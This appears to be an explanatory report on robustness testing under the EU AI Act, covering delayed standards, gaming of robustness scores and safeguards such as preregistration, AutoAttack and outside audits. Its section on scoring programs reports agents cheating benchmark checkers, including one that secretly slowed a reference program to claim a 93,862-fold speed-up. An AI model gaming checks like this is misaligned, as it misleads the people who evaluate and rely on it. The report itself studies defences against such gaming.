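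CEN and CENELEC are late with the standards. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025) then announced exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on providers' quality management. The Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

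The standard for robustness is further behind, and its draft number has become confusing. AESIA's guide and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call prEN 18229-2 the future standard for accuracy and robustness. But by July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency.

Accuracy and robustness are now separate parts of the same series. The project pages of DIN, the German standards institute, list accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5 of the *AI trustworthiness framework*, both with a start date of 4 August 2026. The page for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a description of a standard on transparency.

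A separate draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, covers the attacks in paragraph 5. According to iTeh Standards, it went out for comment in May 2026, so it is further along than the robustness standard.

The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 15. Nolte and colleagues want the guidelines to explain how to choose an accuracy metric, especially one that a provider will also use to measure robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2026) report that no standard, benchmark, guideline or court decision yet explains what an "appropriate level of accuracy" is. They say it is uncertain whether anyone is developing the benchmarks that paragraph 2 mentions.

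In 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because of the missing standards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* and European Parliament Research, Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the high-risk areas listed in Annex III, such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Papers that predate the change give earlier dates.

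### How detailed the standards should be

Tamponi and colleagues argue that a general standard can't be specific enough about robustness to be useful. They compare two neural networks that analyze medical images. One detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, and researchers tested it with six kinds of attack at three strengths. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. A different team trained it on X-rays from a hospital in China and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Neither test would be much use for assessing the other network's main risk.

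They therefore propose two levels of standards. General standards would set out shared terms and principles, and standards for each field would list the likely perturbations, their causes and suitable tests. Because technology changes faster than standards do, the standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended methods and benchmarks, and providers could propose additions.

The Commission's request for standards partly supports this proposal. It allows requirements for particular fields and asks for at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from. But the plans so far are mostly general. The summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy standard as "not specific to any particular sector".

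Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are more doubtful about detailed rules. They write that prescribed metrics or uniform thresholds "cannot work", because high-risk systems are too varied and the choices involve value judgments. Experts often disagree about acceptable error rates, and standards bodies usually avoid such questions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to focus on procedure, leaving the most important choices to providers and, ultimately, to the authorities that enforce the Act.

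A fixed metric can also become a target, as the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C did for image classifiers. Tamponi and colleagues recognise part of the problem, warning that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. Their repository would make updates easier, but providers could also use it to promote tests that their own systems pass. Tamponi and colleagues suggest treating these proposals as information only, which would reduce that risk.

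The two positions are fairly close. Tamponi and colleagues don't want one metric for every system, and a standard for a particular field could require certain test conditions without setting a universal pass mark. For chest X-rays, it might require images from other hospitals and scanners. A provider could then not leave out a scanner on which its system did badly, although it could still train specifically for the test. This approach needs many more standards, though, and CEN and CENELEC are already more than a year late with the general ones.

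The public also has little insight into how the standards are developed. Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright restricts access even to finished standards. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Enforcement over accuracy claims

The Act gives little guidance on how a provider may advertise its scores. Under Recital 74, providers should describe expected performance clearly and without "misleading statements". Recitals are not strictly binding, although Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's highest court gives them considerable weight. The binding duty to declare accuracy metrics in the instructions for use does not yet apply.

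General consumer law can already apply to misleading accuracy claims. In the United States, the attorney general of Texas announced a settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose AI software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that its summaries almost never contained serious invented statements. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

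Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to explain what the metric means and how it calculated the result whenever it advertises such figures. Under that agreement, a hospital could at least ask whether "severe" excluded errors that its own doctors would consider serious.

The settlement shows that a state can act on a doubtful accuracy claim without an AI-specific law. No court ruled on the evidence, so the settlement does not establish that the advertised rate was false. It also set no minimum accuracy, and it concerned errors in ordinary use, not performance under changed conditions or attack.

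## Safeguards against robustness hacking

The law leaves most choices about a robustness test to the provider, so protection against robustness hacking depends largely on how developers, buyers and benchmark organisers run and report their tests. No single safeguard covers every kind of gaming. For example, a written plan stops a developer from switching metrics after seeing the results, but it doesn't strengthen a weak attack.

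### Fixing the test in advance

Advance registration makes it harder to pick the most flattering metric, condition or run. Before testing, the developer writes down the metric, threat model, test conditions, number of runs and pass mark, and gives the dated plan to someone who will keep it unchanged. Readers can then compare the published results with the plan. Medical researchers register clinical trials in the same way.

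The plan has to be specific. Owotogbe and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy under random noise of a stated severity. They also want auditors to justify whatever the test leaves out. A developer who wants to exclude fog then has to give a reason before knowing how the system performs in it.

The metric should weight each error by the harm it causes. In the earlier screening example, accuracy stayed at 95% while missed illnesses rose from 5 to 35 and false alarms fell from 45 to 15. If doctors consider a missed illness 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm rises from 5 × 20 + 45 = 145 to 35 × 20 + 15 = 715. The plan has to state the weight, because a developer who chose it after seeing the results could pick 1 and report no change.

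An adaptive attack is harder to plan in advance because its designer changes it in response to what fails. The plan can still specify what the attackers know, how much time they have and how many attempts they get. Stating the threat model also protects an honest developer. Carlini and colleagues write that someone who beats a defence by exceeding the stated limits on the attack has found something useful but hasn't refuted the developer's claim.

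Registration fails if the developer tests privately first and then registers the plan that worked. It can also lock in a bad choice of metric, such as plain accuracy for melanoma. No study appears to have tested whether registration makes robustness scores more trustworthy. The case for it rests on evidence that choices made after seeing the results can change a score.

### Reporting all the results

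Reporting separate figures for each metric, group and severity makes it harder to hide a weakness in an average. Each figure should have an error margin, and a test with several budgets should show the full curve of results across them. If the developer also lists every run, readers can judge how much of the best result may be due to luck.

Reports on defences against attack usually leave out the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model, so readers can't tell how much accuracy was lost in making the model robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected this figure for 184 published defences. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, the defended models had an average clean accuracy of 87.5%, about 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On the harder CIFAR-100, the gap was 17.5 points. Only about half of the 184 comparisons used exactly the same design, and for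 those, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14.0 points. The ordinary figures also come from other projects with their own training methods, so the gap is only a rough measure of the accuracy lost to the defence.

A more thorough form of reporting is multiverse analysis, which Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted from psychology to study fairness. It has four steps:

1. List every decision in the evaluation that could reasonably have gone another way.
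2. List the options for each decision.
3. Calculate the result for every combination of options.
4. Publish the whole distribution, and work out which decisions cause most of the variation.

Their models used US census data to predict whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. The fairness measure compared racial groups on two error rates and took the larger gap, which could range from 0 (equal) to 1 (as unequal as possible). The researchers varied how to group people by race (two options), whether to leave out certain groups (two) and which part of the population to test on (seven). This gave 28 ways to evaluate the same model.

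For 94.51% of the 61,440 trained models, the best and worst of the 28 scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. Someone could have made that model look fair by reporting the second evaluation, without changing the model.

This spread is probably much larger than a robustness test would show. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data, and some of the 28 evaluations measured the largest gap between any two groups, so a few people could make the score extreme. An accuracy score based on thousands of images varies much less.

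Multiverse analysis can fail if the developer chooses the list of options badly. Simson and colleagues included the option of leaving out racial groups to show its effect, but they strongly advise against leaving groups out in practice. A developer could fill the list with easy conditions or omit the hardest one, so it is a good idea to register the list in advance.

The workload is manageable if only the evaluation varies, because the developer doesn't have to retrain the model. When Simson and colleagues also varied the model's design, a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the decisions that mattered most. The sample has to be random because an automated search for good scores would mostly test favourable combinations. The hypothetical developer could publish all 300 possible robustness scores after 60 test runs, and readers could see whether the advertised score came from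 the middle or the top of the range.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Developers can't raise a score by choosing a weak attack if they all have to use the same strong one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack for this purpose. It combines four attacks on image classifiers and requires no tuning. Two follow the gradient, and a third searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier get it wrong. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's outputs, so masked gradients don't stop it.

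A badly chosen step size is a common fault in gradient attacks. AutoAttack fixes this by starting with large steps and checking its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the error, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

The second fault occurs when a classifier is so confident that the usual error measure has almost no gradient. AutoAttack also uses a measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the classifier's scores. For a correctly classified image, it is

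−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest class scores. With scores of 10, 7 and 5, the result is −0.6. If a developer multiplies all the scores by 100, the classifier makes the same decisions with nearly 100% confidence, but the result is still −0.6 and the attack can continue.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and by more than ten points for 13 classifiers. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

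*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public ranking built on AutoAttack. It lists each model's AutoAttack score next to its "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest accuracy measured under any accepted attack. The table gives some of the largest corrections.

| Test set | Defence | AutoAttack score | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
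| CIFAR-10 | Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

For 94 of the 98 defences in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table, the two figures are within 0.4 points of each other. This may mean that AutoAttack is usually accurate, or that few people have designed attacks against those models. MeanSparse lost first place after its score was corrected, and the top model now scores 73.71%. But Bunzel, writing in July 2026, still describes MeanSparse as the most robust model and gives its uncorrected score of 75.28%.

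The ranking is also ageing. In April 2026, the table had no entry newer than 2024.

AutoAttack can fail badly on unusual defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that AutoAttack succeeded on at most 52% of CIFAR-100 images, while an adaptive attack succeeded on more than 85%. Developers can also tailor a defence to AutoAttack, as with any fixed test. To counter this, RobustBench restricts the kinds of model it accepts and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

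### Checking that the attack works

The 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist of common mistakes to help testers recognise a weak attack. One simple check is to remove the budget, which limits how much an attacker can change an image. Without that limit, an attacker can always fool the classifier, so an attack that still fails must be faulty.

If a defence relies on a secret, Carlini and colleagues also recommend checking that an attacker cannot work it out from the system's answers. A defence that adds the same random numbers to every output fails this check, because the attacker can find the numbers by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

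*Indicators of Attack Failure* says that researchers mostly neglected this advice, and Croce and Hein found inflated scores even in papers that had tried to follow it. Later work therefore turned some of the advice into automatic tests.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, plant a weakness in the defended model and see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, they proceed as follows:

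1. Make randomly altered copies of the image, some well within the budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. Keep the defended network but replace its last layer with a new one. Train this layer to put the original image and the slightly altered copies in one class and the copies at the limit in another.
3. Check that the new classifier sorts all these copies correctly. Every copy at the limit is then a change within the budget that is known to alter the answer.
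4. Run the developer's original attack on the new classifier. If it often finds no such change, it is too weak to support a claim about the real defence.

They also try random changes, to make sure the planted weakness isn't too easy to find. A defence that detects and rejects suspicious images needs a second test, in which the attacker tries to trigger the detector. Without this test, an attack that ignored the detector could pass.

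The team applied the method to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and the team broke the other two with stronger attacks. The thirteen were examples of weak evaluations, so the result does not show that most evaluations are weak. An attack can pass the test and still miss a real weakness that is harder to find than the planted one.

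*Indicators of Attack Failure* instead defines six warning signs to check for while a gradient attack runs, and suggests a fix for each.

| Warning sign | Likely problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or impossible to calculate | Part of the model blocks the gradient | Use an approximate gradient for that part |
| Tiny random changes to the image alter the error by 10% or more | The gradient is too noisy to follow | Average over many random versions |
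| The attack fooled the model along the way but returned a later, harmless image | A programming error | Return the best image |
| The error still changes by 1% or more in the last ten steps | The attack stopped too early | Use more or larger steps |
| The attack fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one | The attack ignores part of the defence | Adapt the attack to the whole defence |
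| The attack fails even without a budget | The search is stuck | Change the error measure |

The four most widely used attack libraries contained the programming error in the third row, so a careful researcher using standard software could have reported an inflated score. The last two repairs still require an expert. A stronger attack may still succeed even if no warning sign appears, just as software that passes all its tests may still have bugs.

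*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) combines a quick check for masked gradients with more than 50 attacks. According to the paper, 92% of the set-ups the check flagged had masked gradients. This figure doesn't measure how many cases the check missed.

Attacks can also have bugs that make a defence look weaker than it is. The 2024 paper on the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence recommends saving the altered images and using a separate program to test them against the original model.

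### Using language models to write attacks

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert hours or days, so researchers have started to automate the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave language-model agents the paper and code for a defence and asked them to write a program that could fool the defence. The benchmark contained 51 real implementations of defences and 24 versions that researchers had simplified as teaching exercises.

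An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The best agent on real code broke 21%, so an agent's failure to break a defence was almost no evidence that the defence was robust. Today's models are much more capable, but there appear to be no published scores for them on this benchmark.

While preparing the benchmark, the team found another obstacle to independent testing. They selected 211 papers that described defences and had public code, but after a few hours of work on each, they could run the code from only 46. Missing instructions and outdated software were common causes of failure. Developers could help outsiders check their claims by publishing code that still runs.

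More recent agents can invent attacks as well as adapt them. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and proposes this kind of search as the minimum test for a defence.

### Hidden and renewed test sets

A hidden test set stops developers from training on the test or tuning their settings to it. The organiser keeps the questions or images, runs the system on them and publishes only the score. Because repeated scoring leaks information about the test, organisers can limit the number of submissions and replace the test set from time to time.

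Test questions are harder to keep secret when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the organiser has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them. It is safest to treat these questions as public after their first use.

If an organiser replaces a benchmark's questions, a lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder. The organiser can check this by running both sets on older systems whose developers could not have seen either one. If these systems lose an average of four points on the new set and a recent system loses 11, the difference in difficulty leaves about seven points unexplained, and tuning to the old set is a likely cause.

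The benefit of renewing test questions will vary. Rewriting the prompts of the 2024 safety benchmark, for example, lowered scores only slightly. Keeping questions hidden also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes, though publishing each set after retiring it would partly solve this.

### Attacking the scoring program

Many benchmarks for AI agents use a program to check whether the agent has completed a task. If an agent can trick this program, its score may stay high under changed conditions even though it no longer does the task. Zhong and colleagues, who found that agents could cheat on 16% of the tasks in their audit, also developed a way to repair the checkers. It uses three language models in turn:

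1. The first tries to pass the check without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, the second changes the checker to block the trick.
3. The third tries to do the task honestly. If the new checker rejects its solution, the system discards the change.

The cycle repeats up to ten times per task, and tasks that use similar checkers share their repairs. The first model can read the checker's code, which helps it find tricks that a model without access would probably miss. On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, the score is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the agent's program. The first model secretly slowed down the reference program, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. A stronger model without access to the code never found this trick in 49 attempts.

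Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash for the repairs, then tested the new checkers with stronger models, sometimes giving those models hints about known tricks. In Terminal Bench, the second benchmark, agents carry out tasks by typing commands.

| Benchmark | Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro with hints | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 76% | 0% |
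| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 without hints | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro with hints | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 39% | 17% |

The KernelBench results come from one task, but all the tasks in that set use the same checker. Terminal Bench is more varied, which probably explains why the method worked less well there.

A stricter checker can also reject honest work. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. On KernelBench, the final checker at first rejected every honest solution. To save time, the team had replaced the third model with a single reference solution, which didn't use a standard function that most honest solutions need. Nobody noticed that the checker now blocked this function. After a further repair, it accepted as many honest solutions as the original checker had.

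Some tasks can't be fixed. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the checker can't distinguish this from ordinary deletion. The method also can't stop a developer who controls the test from giving the agent the answers, which only an outside tester can prevent.

### Outside auditors and monitoring

An outside auditor who brings their own data can prevent a developer from altering the test images, leaving out difficult ones or hiding bad runs. Owotogbe and colleagues (October 2026) drew up 44 requirements for such audits, based on 74 studies and a survey of 128 practitioners. Several of them address robustness hacking directly:

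- The auditor must be independent, disclose their methods and have enough access to support their conclusion.
- The audit must state what kind of access the auditor had. Some can only query the system, while others can inspect the model itself or the developer's records.
- After release, the company must monitor the system against limits set in advance. Changes in the model, data, users or likely attacks must trigger a new assessment.
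- If the system depends on another company's model or service, the audit must state how limited access to it weakens the conclusion.

The last requirement came from the practitioners' comments. The practitioners supported all 43 others, with 81.2% of ratings in agreement. Their support is weak evidence that the requirements work, because only about 8% of the people invited replied, and almost everyone would support a requirement such as auditor independence. Nobody has yet tested the requirements in real audits.

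An auditor who can only query a system may be unable to run the strongest attacks or notice masked gradients. An auditor is also less independent if the company chooses and pays them. The company may also give the auditor better answers than it gives its customers, but the auditor can reduce the risk of special treatment by testing a copy that a customer already uses.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that six US companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. How much this protects against robustness hacking will depend on whether the auditors run their own tests or only review the companies' results.

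Monitoring can reveal problems that every earlier test missed, including that a test didn't resemble real use. In the London mammography trial, researchers could see without waiting for diagnoses that the system was flagging too many women, and they saw it within two weeks. Missed cancers would have taken much longer to discover, so a company should also run some cases with known answers through the system.

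### A reporting sheet for an invented system

Suppose a company sells software that looks for firearms and knives in X-ray images of cabin bags at airports. Before the test, it registers this plan:

| Entry | Plan |
|---|---|
| Use | Version 3.0 picks out bags for staff to search by hand |
| Harm from errors | A missed weapon could cost lives. A false alarm costs a two-minute search, and staff can search up to 5% of harmless bags |
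| Pass marks | The 95% confidence interval for weapons found lies entirely above 90%. The software finds at least 80% of each type of weapon. False alarms stay at or below 5% |
| Conditions | The current scanner, an older scanner, a planned new scanner, and tightly packed bags on the current scanner |
| Threat model | A smuggler knows how the software works and can rearrange the bag, but can't alter the image. With ten tries per weapon, at most 10% of weapons get through |
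| Left out | Ceramic knives, because the company doesn't claim to detect them |
| Tester and data | An outside laboratory packs 10,000 bags, of which 300 contain a firearm and 200 a knife. It tests a copy of the software from an airport |

The laboratory reports the results for each condition separately:

| Condition | Weapons found (95% interval) | Firearms | Knives | False alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
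| Current scanner | 96.0% (93.9–97.4%) | 99.0% | 91.5% | 3.0% | Pass |
| Older scanner | 93.0% (90.4–94.9%) | 98.0% | 85.5% | 4.2% | Pass |
| New scanner | 86.0% (82.7–88.8%) | 96.0% | 71.0% | 2.2% | Fail |
| Tightly packed bags | 91.0% (88.2–93.2%) | 92.0% | 89.5% | 4.4% | Fail |

A less careful report could have hidden both failures. The software found an average of 91.5% of weapons across the four conditions, above the 90% pass mark. Its plain accuracy was slightly higher on the new scanner than on the current one (97.21% against 96.95%), because fewer false alarms made up for the missed knives. For tightly packed bags, reporting only the measured 91.0% would have hidden that the interval extends below the pass mark.

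The rest of the sheet covers the attack, the history of the test and what happens next:

| Entry | Report |
|---|---|
| Attack | Testers acting as smugglers got 9 of 60 weapons through on the first try and 27 of 60 (45%) within ten tries. Fail |
| Check on the attack | The same testers got 20 of 20 weapons past a deliberately weakened copy of the software |
| All runs | Two. In the first, the software found only 87% of weapons on the older scanner. The company corrected a brightness setting, and the laboratory repeated every test with new bags |
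| Comparison | Version 2.0, which had trained on images from only one scanner, found 97.0% of weapons on the current scanner and 88.0% on the older one |
| Monitoring | Each month, airport staff send through 100 bags with dummy weapons. If the software finds fewer than 88, the company investigates. Any new scanner or software version requires a new test |
| Claim the company may make | "Finds at least 90% of weapons in normally packed bags on the current and older scanners, if three in five are firearms, with no more than 5% false alarms. Did not pass with the new scanner, tightly packed bags or smugglers who can practise." |
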